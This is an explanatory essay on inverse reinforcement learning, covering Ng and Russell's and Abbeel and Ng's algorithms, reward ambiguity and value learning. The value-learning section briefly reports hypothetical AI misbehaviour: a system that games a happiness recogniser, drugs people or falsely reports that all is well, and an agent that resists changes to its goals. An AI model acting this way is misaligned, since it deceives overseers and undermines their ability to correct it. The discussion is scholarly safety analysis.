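# From apprenticeship learning to RLHF reward models: how machines came to learn what people want

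## The problem and what was hoped for

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what reward an agent is pursuing from how it behaves. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns each situation a number for how desirable it is, and a program searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, posed the inverse problem in 1998, and *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the first machine-learning algorithms for it. Over the next two decades, the idea of learning a reward from people instead of writing one spread from small simulated tasks into AI safety. It then reached language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model against a score learned from people's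 judgements.

The practical motive was that rewards are hard to write. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the example of highway driving. A driver keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, stays off the kerb and well away from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. A reward function for driving needs a weight for each of these to set the trade-offs between them. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently, but they did not believe they could confidently write down a reward for "driving well".

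Abbeel and Ng added that a driver may be maximising "personal happiness", which is easy to state in English, but a learning program needs happiness defined as an explicit function of states, such as which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit something. In practice, engineers tweaked the reward by hand until the machine did what they wanted. Abbeel and Ng thought this was a significant barrier to wider use of reinforcement learning. They based this judgement on conversations with engineers in industry and their own work with robots, not on a survey or measurement.

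### A two-lane road

The usual model for problems of this kind is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the current state and action), a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function R. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a car on a two-lane road can be in one of three states: the right lane behind a slow truck, the left lane, or a collision. In the right lane, the driver can stay there without risk or try to change lanes, which succeeds with probability 0.95 and causes a collision with probability 0.05. Once the car is in the left lane or a collision, it stays in that state. Each step earns a reward of 1 in the right lane, 2 in the left lane, and −20 in a collision.

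A policy is a rule, possibly random, that says which action the agent takes in each state. The value of a policy π from a state s is the total reward the agent can expect by following it, with later rewards counting for less:

V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s

With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts nine tenths as much as the same reward now, and a constant reward r collected for ever is worth r / (1 − 0.9), or 10r. Staying in the right lane is therefore worth 10, being in the left lane 20, and a collision −200. The value of changing lanes is the present reward plus the discounted average of what may follow:

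1 + 0.9 × (0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × (−200)) = 9.1

The optimal policy is the one with the highest value, which here is staying, at 10 against 9.1. Reinforcement learning starts from the rewards and finds that policy.

IRL starts from a demonstration, a recorded example of someone doing the task. Here the driver is in the right lane at each step and chooses to stay there. Suppose an observer knows the road and the rewards for the two lanes but not the reward for a collision. The same arithmetic shows that staying is at least as good as changing whenever the collision reward is −18 or lower. If the driver chose well, the observer has learned something about how much she minds a crash, though not the exact number.

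### Copying an action and inferring a reward

A more direct way to learn from the driver is to copy her. A program can label each recorded state with the action the driver took, then fit a rule from states to actions as it would with any other labelled data. Abbeel and Ng noted that most earlier methods of learning from an expert worked this way.

If the traffic thins and the risk of a collision when changing lanes drops from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, changing is now worth 17.02 while staying is still worth 10, so the driver would change lanes. A program that copies her actions would stay behind the truck, because that is what she did in the examples it learned from. A program that had learned her reward could recalculate with the new risk and change lanes.

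A second kind of copying reproduces a whole path instead of single actions. In 1997, Christopher Atkeson and Stefan Schaal had a robot arm repeat a demonstrated movement, using a reward that penalised squared deviation from it. Abbeel and Ng pointed out that this suits only tasks where the goal is to follow a particular path. Highway traffic is different each time, so blindly repeating an expert's trajectory would not work.

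*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) distinguishes two purposes for inferring a reward. *Reward learning* means estimating the unknown reward as accurately as possible, because the reward is what one wants to know. For example, a biologist might want to model how an animal learns, or a poker program could do better against weak human players if it could estimate their fondness for certain hands. *Apprenticeship learning* means using an expert's actions to decide one's own behaviour. One can do this by imitating the expert, or by inferring a reward and then planning with it.

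A learner can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the other, so Ramachandran and Amir measured them differently. They scored reward learning by the distance between the estimated and true rewards, and apprenticeship learning by how much value the learner's policy loses compared with the best policy for the true reward. Suppose the driver's collision reward is −20 and the observer guesses −150. The guess is a large error in reward learning. In heavy traffic, the apprenticeship learner loses no value, because the best policy under either reward is to stay in the right lane. In thin traffic, the same guess keeps the learner behind the truck, and it loses 7.02 in value.

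### Value learning

A separate group of writers came to the same problem because they were concerned about machines far more capable than people. They proposed value learning, the idea that an AI system should learn what people want instead of being built around a hand-written objective. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes such hypothetical systems as ones that "learn human values and then try to act according to those values".

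*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) starts from the mathematician I. J. Good's prediction that very intelligent machines would repeatedly improve themselves. Dewey reasoned that the fate of human values would then depend on those machines' goals. A reinforcement learner tries to maximise its expected reward, which is not a human goal, so its actions would often conflict with what people want. Dewey proposed agents that learn and maximise an initially unknown utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are), provided the designers tell them what counts as evidence about it. Designers would still have to specify how a machine should interpret that evidence, even though they would no longer have to write down what is valuable.

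The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In his illustration, as retold by a commenter on the discussion page *value learning*, someone writes a description of a set of values on paper and seals it in an envelope, and the agent's final goal is to realise those values. The goal is fixed from the start, but the agent does not know what the values are.

Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, set out at more length why hand-written goals would fail. His example of a failed goal was a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard to train a recogniser of happy faces, voices and body language and then have a powerful system produce as much recognised happiness as it could. Soares objected that the cheapest way to do this is to manufacture vast numbers of small animatronic figures that set off the recogniser. One can insist on real humans, and then the system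 drugs them; one can forbid drugs, and then it stimulates the pleasure centres of their brains. Each patch closes one route while the system goes on maximising the same wrong quantity. (Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.)

Russell had stated this worry in general terms in 2014. An optimiser whose objective depends on only some of the variables will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. Most of these arguments concerned machines nobody had built, but Soares gave one real case. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported in 2002 that a genetic algorithm, set to evolve an oscillating circuit, had turned the tracks of its circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby machines.

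Soares suggested that a program might learn to recognise good outcomes from examples, as programs already learn to recognise cats in videos, a task for which nobody can write a rule by hand. A more ambitious design, which he called a "do what I mean" architecture, would build a model of its human operator and extract the operator's preferences from it. He counted Ng and Russell's IRL as a technique of this sort, but he also saw a gap in it, because a reward defined over observations misses the difference between an outcome that is good and one that only looks good. Suppose an operator has a friend who must go into hiding. The machine can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, report that all is well and spend the savings on making the operator's life more pleasant. The second course may look better going by what the operator observes, but almost anyone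 who knew the facts would reject it.

In 2016, Russell, Dewey and the physicist Max Tegmark also suggested IRL as a route to what they called value alignment. Russell went on to build a research programme for safe AI around the idea.

Learning values also poses a risk that learning facts does not. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, observed that an agent's existing values can affect how willing it is to learn new ones and how likely it is to manipulate the learning process. If an agent expects to lose its current goals, those goals may give it a reason to stop the process.

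### Seven hopes

Engineers trying to make a car drive well and theorists worried about superintelligence wanted different things from the same technique. It is useful to distinguish at least seven hopes, because a method can satisfy one and fail another.

*Recovery* is the hope of finding the reward that the agent actually pursues. This was the original problem. Russell's 1998 statement of it, which Ramachandran and Amir quote, begins with determining the reward function "that an agent is optimizing". Ng and Russell had natural systems in mind as well as human experts. Biology offered some encouragement, because simple hand-made rewards had often been enough to explain complicated movement, as Abbeel and Ng noted. One such account explains prim​ates' limb movements by supposing that they keep the motion as smooth as possible. On the two-lane road, recovery would mean arriving at −20.

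*Transfer* is the hope that a reward function learned in one situation will still guide behavior well in a new one. Abbeel and Ng described the reward function as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", and called this a presupposition of the whole field of reinforcement learning. The reason to believe it, according to Ramachandran and Amir, is that a learner who knows the reward can compute a new policy when the environment changes.

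An engineer may care about neither, as long as the car drives well. *Matching the teacher* means performing at least as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own reward. Abbeel and Ng made this the aim of their algorithm, which they tested on gridworlds and simulated driving.

The expert may also make mistakes. A machine learning from a driver who brakes too late should not conclude that she wanted to. *Separating error from value* is the hope that machines will not learn people's mistakes as their wishes. Inferring what people want from what they do requires an assumption about how the two are related. The common one, still present in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), is that people act effectively to get what they want. Abbeel and Ng loosened this assumption early on by supposing that the expert tries to maximise a reward "without necessarily succeeding".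 Ramachandran and Amir listed as one advantage of their approach that the expert need not be infallible.

*Keeping uncertainty* means that the machine keeps track of which rewards are still possible and acts accordingly. The observer of the right-lane driver can tell only that her collision reward is −18 or lower, so both −20 and −150 fit the record. In thin traffic, −20 is a reason to change lanes and −150 a reason to stay, so a machine that settled on one of them too early could confidently make the wrong choice. Ramachandran and Amir argued that for this reason the learner needs a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single answer. Soares wanted a learner that detects where its training data gives little information and asks its operators. He also saw that the machine might ask its questions in a bad order, spending a week on wind patterns and another on differences in elevation,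 and ask whether brains matter only long after the programmers had lost interest.

*Plain observation* is the hope that a machine can learn what people want from their ordinary conduct, without asking questions. Russell's 1998 statement gave the learner measurements of the agent's behaviour over time and in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment, but no way to ask the agent anything. Observation is appealing because people go about their lives whether or not a machine is watching, while lessons and interviews take up somebody's time. Abbeel and Ng's comparison with teaching a young adult to drive is slightly different, because the teacher gives a demonstration for the pupil's benefit. Plain observation is also in some tension with the wish for a machine that asks when it is unsure.

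*Wide scope* is the hope of covering human values in general rather than one task. Soares thought that a "do what I mean" system could potentially achieve "full, direct coverage of the complexity of human value", without programmers having to hand-code everything or compose exactly the right training set. Contributors to the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, later called this "ambitious value learning", which *Value Learning*, a sequence of posts, uses to mean giving an AI the correct utility function so as to avoid catastrophe. This is far more ambitious than learning a set of weights for driving, where Abbeel and Ng could assume a known list of features and one expert at the wheel. Soares had to ask whose preferences count, including whether those of children, animals and future people do, and how to settle conflicts between them.

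## Ng and Russell, 2000: inferring a reward from optimal behaviour

*Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) posed the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour, sensory inputs and a model of the environment. Russell had two uses in mind, apprenticeship learning and building computational models of human and animal behaviour. Researchers who build such models cannot look up the reward function of a person or an animal, so they have to guess or infer it.

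Economists had already worked on related problems. Russell cited Thomas Sargent's 1978 work on estimating firms' demand for labour, and a 1994 paper in which John Rust asked whether people really behave as the theory of optimal planning requires. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* assumes that the agent does behave optimally. In the simplest case, the agent sees the state it is in, so the observer can ignore its sensory inputs. The observer knows the agent's entire policy and all the transition probabilities, and only has to find the reward.

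### Which rewards fit the behaviour

Suppose the environment has N states. Ng and Russell let the reward depend only on the state, so a reward function is a vector R of N numbers. For each action a, P_a is an N × N table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that action a takes the agent from state i to state j. As shorthand, a1 stands for whatever the expert does in each state, even if that is "turn left" in one and "go straight" in another.

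The value of following the expert's policy for ever is the present reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent ends up next:

V = R + γP_a1 V, and therefore V = (I − γP_a1)^−1 R

Here γ is the discount factor and I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because γ is below 1. It equals the sum I + γP_a1 + γ²P_a1² + …, so its entry in row i and column j is the expected number of times an agent starting in state i is in state j, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying the inverse by R gives the expected total discounted reward from each starting state.

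The expert's policy is optimal if she could never gain by taking some other action a once and then going back to her policy. The reward for the present state is the same whichever action she takes, so only the value of the next state matters. That gives P_a1 V ≥ P_a V, and substituting the expression for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)^−1 R ≥ 0, for every action a other than a1

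There is one inequality for each alternative action in each state. A reward makes the expert's policy optimal if and only if it satisfies all of them.

A very small world shows how much this leaves open. It has two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and move, which always work. The discount factor is 0.9. The expert moves from A to B and then stays there, so her action always leads to B and the other action always leads to A. Staying in B for ever is worth 10R(B), and starting from A is worth R(A) + 9R(B). The condition says that being in B next must be worth at least as much as being in A next:

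10R(B) − (R(A) + 9R(B)) = R(B) − R(A) ≥ 0

So every reward with R(B) at least as large as R(A) fits, including (0, 1), (−100, 3) and (7, 7.001). The pair (0, 0) also fits, because every policy is optimal when all rewards are zero, including hers. Zero everywhere is therefore a solution to any IRL problem of this kind. Ng and Russell saw that requiring the expert's policy to be the only optimal one barely helps, because this excludes (0, 0) but still admits (0, 0.000001).

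### Choosing among them

Ng and Russell therefore had to add criteria for choosing a reward from the set. They preferred rewards under which the expert's choice beats the next-best action by a wide margin, since such a reward clearly separates her policy from others. They also preferred small rewards, which they took to be simpler. Combining the two gives

maximise Σ_s [Q(s, a1) − max over a ≠ a1 of Q(s, a)] − λ Σ_s |R(s)|

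where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following the expert from then on. The reward must satisfy the optimality condition, and no entry of R may exceed a fixed bound R_max in size, because otherwise one could widen the margin for ever by multiplying all the rewards. The second sum is an L1 penalty, which charges for the absolute size of each reward, and λ sets how heavily it counts. This is a linear program, a problem of maximising a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, and standard software solves such problems quickly.

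As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, the L1 penalty tends to leave the reward at zero in all but a few states. Adding a third state C to the small world shows this happening. Let the agent go from any state to any other in one step, let the expert always go to B and stay there, and set R_max to 1. Under the optimality condition, R(B) must be at least as large as R(A) and R(C). The program's answer then depends on λ:

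| Penalty λ | R(A) | R(B) | R(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1.35 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| between 1.35 and 2.7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| above 2.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ng and Russell noted that, in general, there is a value λ₀ above which the best solution is a reward of zero everywhere. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skanda Vaidyanath's review of the paper, concludes that the best setting is just below λ₀, where the reward is as simple as it can be without being zero everywhere.

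The expert's behaviour is the same in all three rows, so the rows differ only because of the analyst's choice of λ. The true reward might be different again. Suppose it is 0 at A, 1 at B and 0.5 at C. If someone closes B, the expert will go to C, but a planner using any row of the table would treat A and C as equally good and might settle in A. The record doesn't show which of the two she prefers, because B was available every time she made a choice.

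It is reasonable to prefer large margins and small rewards, but these preferences are assumptions about rewards, and the demonstration provides no evidence for them. Ramachandran and Amir later made such assumptions explicit as a prior, which gives each reward a probability before any behaviour is observed.

### Large worlds and recorded paths

A table with one reward per state is impossible when the state is, say, a position and a speed. For such cases Ng and Russell wrote the reward as a weighted sum of known features:

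R(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + α₂φ₂(s) + … + α_dφ_d(s)

The functions φ of the state are chosen in advance, and the program has to find the weights α. Because the reward is a weighted sum of these functions, the value of a policy is a weighted sum with the same weights, V = α₁V₁ + … + α_dV_d, where Vᵢ is the value the policy would have if φᵢ were the whole reward. The problem therefore stays linear in the unknown weights.

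A world with infinitely many states gives infinitely many inequalities, so Ng and Russell check a finite sample of states. The chosen features may also have no combination that makes the expert exactly optimal, so the program has to allow some violations. It counts a positive margin x as x and a negative one as 2x, so a state where the expert's action looks worse than an alternative by 1 cancels a state where it looks better by 2.

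In a third version the observer has neither the expert's policy nor the transition probabilities, only recorded paths from a fixed starting state. This is closest to watching a real driver. The program averages the discounted feature totals along her paths, which gives an estimate of what her behaviour is worth under any set of weights. It then does the same for a randomly chosen policy and proceeds in rounds:

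1. Solve a linear program for the weights under which the expert does best compared with all the policies collected so far.
2. Use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for that reward.
3. Add this policy to the collection and repeat, until the result is satisfactory.

Each new policy tests the current reward. If it earns more than the expert under those weights, the next round has to find weights under which the expert earns more. The method needs a simulator in which to try policies. It also takes a lot of computation, because every round solves a complete reinforcement learning problem, and even one can be hard. Abbeel and Ng later kept the loop and the feature totals, but required only that the learner's totals match the expert's.

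### A grid, a car and a square

Ng and Russell tested the three versions on simulated tasks. In each, they computed the best behaviour for a known reward, gave that behaviour to the algorithm and compared the reward it produced with the original. Shaz-5 describes the set-ups in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a later reimplementation on the code-sharing site GitHub.

The agent starts in the lower left corner of the 5 by 5 grid, and the episode ends when it reaches the goal in the upper right. It can move in the four compass directions, but 30 per cent of the time it moves in a random direction instead. Only the goal carries a reward. As Ng and Russell raised λ, the fitted reward became simpler. Shaz-5 also obtained a close approximation of the true reward from the behaviour of a trained agent. However, the grid favours this method because its true reward is zero in all states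 but one, and the L1 penalty tends to produce rewards of that shape whether or not they are right.

In the mountain-car task, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, a car must reach the top of a hill. The true reward is −1 for each step until it arrives, with no discounting. Ng and Russell assumed that the reward depends only on position and built it from 26 overlapping bell-shaped functions along the track. Shaz-5 reports that the result captures the structure of the true reward. One of the fitted rewards in Ng and Russell's plots is almost flat at about −2.5, varying by less than a thousandth. This penalty is 2.5 times the true one, but watching the car could not reveal the error, because under either penalty the best driving is to arrive as soon as possible.

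For the version with recorded paths, Ng and Russell replaced the grid with a continuous square. Each action moves the agent 0.2 in the intended direction, with noise, and the true reward is 1 inside a small square in one corner and 0 elsewhere. In each round, they measured the share of states where the learner's actions disagreed with the expert's and the value of the learner's policy. Shaz-5 calls the solutions reasonable. Both quantities measure behaviour, so good scores are stronger evidence that the learner matches the expert in the same square than that it has recovered the true reward.

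The tests used no human experts, and every demonstrator was optimal by construction. Ng and Russell listed noisy and suboptimal behaviour among the problems for future work. They also suggested that when behaviour is far from optimal overall, one could look for rewards that explain it in particular regions of the state space.

Komanduru and Honorio analysed how much data a related method needs in worlds with n states and k actions, where each state leads to at most d others. They found that the number of samples needed grows with d² log(nk), so adding states requires few extra samples if each state leads to few others. This is a good result for finding some reward that generates the expert's policy, which is how they define the task, but it doesn't guarantee that the expert has the same reward.

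### Why a better algorithm would not help

A year before the IRL paper, Ng and Russell had studied the same ambiguity by starting from the reward instead of the behaviour. Designers of reinforcement learning systems often add rewards to guide a program towards its goal. This practice, known as reward shaping, can go wrong. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm reported that a program learning to ride a bicycle, given a bonus for progress towards its destination, learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus repeatedly.

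Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and for each step from s to a next state s′ add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole path, these additions cancel except for −Φ(s₀). The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. The value of every policy from a given starting state changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. A bicycle that rides in a loop loses as much reward moving away from the goal as it gained moving toward it. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other change is guaranteed to preserve the best policy, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number.

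This guarantees a designer that shaping will do no harm, but it is a problem for anyone inferring a reward from behaviour, because Φ can be any function. Suppose the two-state world again has a true reward of 0 in A and 1 in B, and let Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = −5.

| Step | True reward | Added term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 0 | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| B to B | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
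| B to A | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Under the new reward, the agent receives a negative reward for entering B and its largest reward for leaving, yet it still goes to B and stays there. Staying is worth 15, while leaving once and coming back is worth 14.1. Under the true reward, these values are 10 and 9.1. The difference is 0.9 under both rewards, so an observer could not tell them apart even by measuring how strongly the agent prefers one action to the other.

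Ng and Russell's rule that rewards depend only on the state excludes this alternative, because the new reward depends on where the agent goes next. But the rule is an assumption about the expert, and even with it (0, 1) and (−100, 3) both fit. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) attributes the failure to the model rather than to a particular estimator. If two rewards produce the same behaviour, the data look the same under both, so no method that uses only those data can separate them.

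### What a second environment adds

A perfectly rational expert's behaviour shows which action is best, but not by how much. An expert who sometimes takes the second-best action reveals more, provided that her mistakes follow a known pattern. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied such an agent, which maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random (entropy regularisation). Its behaviour follows the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), where τ sets the size of the bonus. With τ = 1, the agent picks an action worth 0.9 more than its only alternative about 71 per cent of the time. An observer who knows τ can calculate the 0.9 difference from that percentage.

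Ng and Russell's inequalities then become equations. For a single environment, Cao and colleagues showed that the rewards consistent with a policy π are those of the form

r(s, a) = τ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

where E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the possible next states. One can put in any function v, and it turns out to be the agent's value function under the resulting reward. Setting v to zero gives τ log π, a reward that merely restates how often the agent does each thing. The free function v plays the same part as the potential Φ, with its sign reversed. So even exact knowledge of the choice probabilities leaves the whole family of shaped rewards standing.

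The way out is to watch agents with the same reward in two different situations. Suppose one has policy π, discount factor γ and value function v, and the other has π̃, γ̃ and ṽ. The reward is the same for both, so the two expressions for it must be equal, and rearranging gives

τ log(π(a|s)/π̃(a|s)) = γE[v(s′)] − γ̃Ẽ[ṽ(s′)] − v(s) + ṽ(s)

for every state and action. The left side comes from observation, and the right side is linear in the unknown values. Cao and colleagues proved that if the two discount factors differ, or if the two environments differ enough, the observer can recover the reward up to a constant. The constant is harmless here, because adding the same amount to every reward for ever does not alter any choice.

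A second discount factor distinguishes the two rewards in the last table, which lead to the same behaviour at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.5, an agent with the true reward still goes to B and stays. An agent with the other reward goes to A, because leaving B gives a reward of 6 immediately, while staying there forever is now worth only 3.

*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains in terms of shaping exactly what "different enough" means for two environments. Identification fails if shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce identical results. Cao and colleagues also gave conditions for identifying rewards that do not depend on the action, and rewards that stay the same over a task of fixed length.

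These theorems show what an observer could determine with perfect information. The observer has to know both policies exactly, know τ, and be right that lapses follow the Boltzmann model and that the reward is the same in both situations. An observer can't change a driver's discount factor but can watch her on a different road, though the observer then has to assume that she wants the same things there.

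With only one environment, one can determine a single reward by assuming part of it. If the reward for one particular action is known in every state, say zero for doing nothing, the formula for r(s, a) becomes a set of equations for v with exactly one solution, and the rest of the reward follows. However, assuming a value other than zero would have fitted the same behaviour and given a different reward.

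### Recovery and transfer

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms this limit and extends it from finite tables to very general spaces of states and actions. For a fixed start and fixed transition probabilities, behaviour identifies the reward only up to potential shaping and changes in situations the agent has no chance of reaching. For example, if the starting point and the road make a collision impossible, it is impossible to infer how bad a collision would be, even from an infinitely long record of behaviour.

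This is a serious restriction for Russell's scientific motive. A biologist who fits a reward to an animal's behaviour in one habitat can rule out some rewards, but can settle on a single one only by adding assumptions that cannot be tested against that behaviour. Even if the expert never made a mistake, Ng and Russell's data would not be enough to determine the reward uniquely.

The usual argument for transferring a reward to a new environment is correct for the expert's own reward, which stays valid when the road changes. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds that this reward can be extended to cover new states, whereas a policy might have to be discarded. But a reward that merely fits the expert's behaviour, like those that ranked A and C equally, may guide a planner well in the old environment and badly in the next. An engineer who reuses a learned reward therefore relies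 on the criteria used to choose it as well as on the demonstration.

Transfer also doesn't require exact recovery. Two rewards that differ by a factor of 2.5 will guide the mountain car equally well on any hill. The ambiguity matters only if the rewards that fit the observed behaviour disagree about decisions the learner will actually face. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) applies this idea to games in which one player, the follower, responds to another. It aims to recover a reward that gives the follower approximately the same best responses as the true one, which is enough to predict or influence the follower. Even this can be impossible when the learner has watched only a single fixed pair of policies.

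## Abbeel and Ng, 2004: matching an expert without recovering the reward

An engineer who only wants a car to drive well does not need to know which of the many rewards that fit a driver's behavior is the driver's own. Abbeel and Ng, then both at Stanford University, built their 2004 algorithm on this observation. It produces a learner that performs about as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own reward, without identifying that reward.

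### Matching the totals

Like Ng and Russell in their larger examples, Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

Each feature lies between 0 and 1. In driving, one feature might be 1 when the car has just hit another car and 0 otherwise, and a second might be 1 whenever the car is in the middle lane. The learner knows the features but not the weights w. The absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, so every reward lies between -1 and 1.

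The feature expectations of a policy π are the discounted totals of these features that the policy can be expected to collect:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

This is a list of k numbers, one for each feature. The value of the policy is w·μ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations are worth the same, whatever the weights are. An approximate match is nearly as good. If μ(π) lies within a distance ε of the expert's feature expectations μ_E, then for every admissible w

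|V(π) − V(π_E)| = |w·μ(π) − w·μ_E|

≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖

≤ ε

The second line is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the third holds because a vector whose entries have absolute values summing to at most 1 has a length of at most 1. The proof doesn't require the expert to drive well, whereas Ng and Russell's inequalities apply only to an optimal policy. Textbooks such as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still present the method as a practical reformulation of IRL that closely matches feature expectations instead of recovering the true weights.

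### Two ways to find a match

The learner needs an estimate of μ_E, which it gets by averaging the discounted feature totals over recorded trips. It also needs a model of the environment and a reinforcement learning program that can find the best policy for any reward it is given. The first version of the algorithm, which Abbeel and Ng called the max-margin method, then works as follows:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
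2. Find the weights, with a length of at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy collected so far by the widest margin t.
3. If t is no larger than ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, find the best policy for the reward with those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

Ng and Russell's loop for recorded paths was similar, but it solved a linear program in each round. Abbeel and Ng limit the length of w, which makes step 2 a quadratic program. A support vector machine, a standard method for separating two sets of points by the widest possible gap, solves the same problem. Here one set contains only μ_E, and the other contains the feature expectations of the learner's policies.

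When the loop stops, no admissible weights let the expert beat all the collected policies by more than ε. So whatever her reward is, at least one collected policy comes within ε of her performance, but which one depends on the reward. Abbeel and Ng offered two ways to proceed. A designer need examine no more than k + 1 of the policies to choose an acceptable one. Alternatively, the learner can mix the policies by drawing one at random before each trip and following it to the end. A mixture's feature expectations are the weighted average of those of its policies, and another quadratic program finds the mixture whose feature expectations are closest to μ_E.

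The projection method does without the quadratic program inside the loop. It keeps track of a single point, the closest match so far:

1. Start at the feature expectations of any policy.
2. Subtract the current point from μ_E and use the difference as the weights. Stop if its length is no more than ε.
3. Find the best policy for that reward and compute its feature expectations.
4. Draw a line from the current point to the new one, move to the place on the line that is nearest to μ_E, and go back to step 2.

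Suppose one feature records whether a car is in the left lane and the other whether it is in the right lane. Multiplying the totals by 1 − γ turns them into shares of discounted time. The first policy always drives on the left, so its feature expectations are (1, 0). The expert divides her time equally between the lanes, so hers are (0.5, 0.5). The first reward weights are the expert's feature expectations minus the policy's, or (−0.5, 0.5). The best policy for that reward always drives on the right, which gives (0, 1). The line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) passes through (0.5, 0.5), so the distance from the expert's point to the line is zero and the method stops. The resulting policy tosses a fair coin before each trip and stays in the chosen lane, which matches the expert's feature expectations exactly.

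The learned weights penalize the left lane and reward the right, but a driver with those preferences would never use the left lane. If the expert chose well, she must value the two lanes equally, since otherwise she would stay in the one she preferred. The learned reward is therefore wrong, but the learner still receives the same reward as the expert, 0.5w₁ + 0.5w₂, whatever the true weights are. Abbeel and Ng state explicitly that their algorithm may not recover the true reward and that its guarantee depends only on matching the expert.

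The two drivers also behave differently, because the expert changes lanes during a trip and the learner never does. As *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, Ziebart and colleagues pointed out in 2008 that many policies can satisfy the matching condition, and their method chose among them. The choice can matter even if only reward matters. If only the left lane earns reward, the expert gets 0.5 on every trip, while the learner gets 1 on half its trips and 0 on the rest. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) requires the learner to match the full distribution of the expert's returns, including when the features are known but the weights are not.

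### Rounds, demonstrations and missing features

Abbeel and Ng proved that both versions stop after at most

n = O( k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) ) )

rounds, where O means "up to a constant factor". The proof shows that each round shrinks the remaining distance to the expert by at least a fixed proportion for as long as that distance exceeds ε. They also worked out how many demonstrations are enough. To come within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ, it suffices to record

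m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

trips. The number of states appears in neither formula, so a much larger road network costs no extra demonstrations if the same features describe it.

With 64 features, this formula still calls for about 100,000 demonstrations to guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, a shortfall of no more than one tenth of the largest possible return. That number is sufficient even in the worst case, and Abbeel and Ng's own experiments needed far fewer.

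Both bounds assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features. If the reward has another component, the learner's shortfall grows at most in proportion to that component's largest value. Suppose the component is worth at most 0.01 per step and γ is 0.99. The learner and the expert can then differ on it by at most 2, when the largest possible total is 100. Abbeel and Ng called this a graceful degradation, which is accurate if the designer left out only something minor.

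*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) gives an example where the omission matters. Five cells in a row carry rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner's only feature records whether it is in the middle cell. An optimal teacher goes to the right-hand end and moves back and forth between the last two cells. A learner that goes to the left-hand end and moves between the first two cells visits the middle cell equally often, so it can match the teacher perfectly on this feature while collecting negative rewards instead of positive ones.

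The teacher can limit the damage by demonstrating a worse policy. If she moves between the third and fourth cells, the learner can mistake this only for moving between the second and third, which loses less reward. Haug and colleagues measured the danger with the teaching risk, a number between 0 and 1. If the true weight vector is scaled to length 1, the teaching risk is the length of the part that lies in directions the learner cannot observe. When the learner perfectly matches the teacher on the features it observes, their true performance differs by at most the teaching risk times the distance between their full feature expectations. In the five-cell world the risk is at its maximum of 1. More demonstrations do not lower it, but giving the learner another feature can, for example by adding a sensor to the car.

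### A grid and a highway

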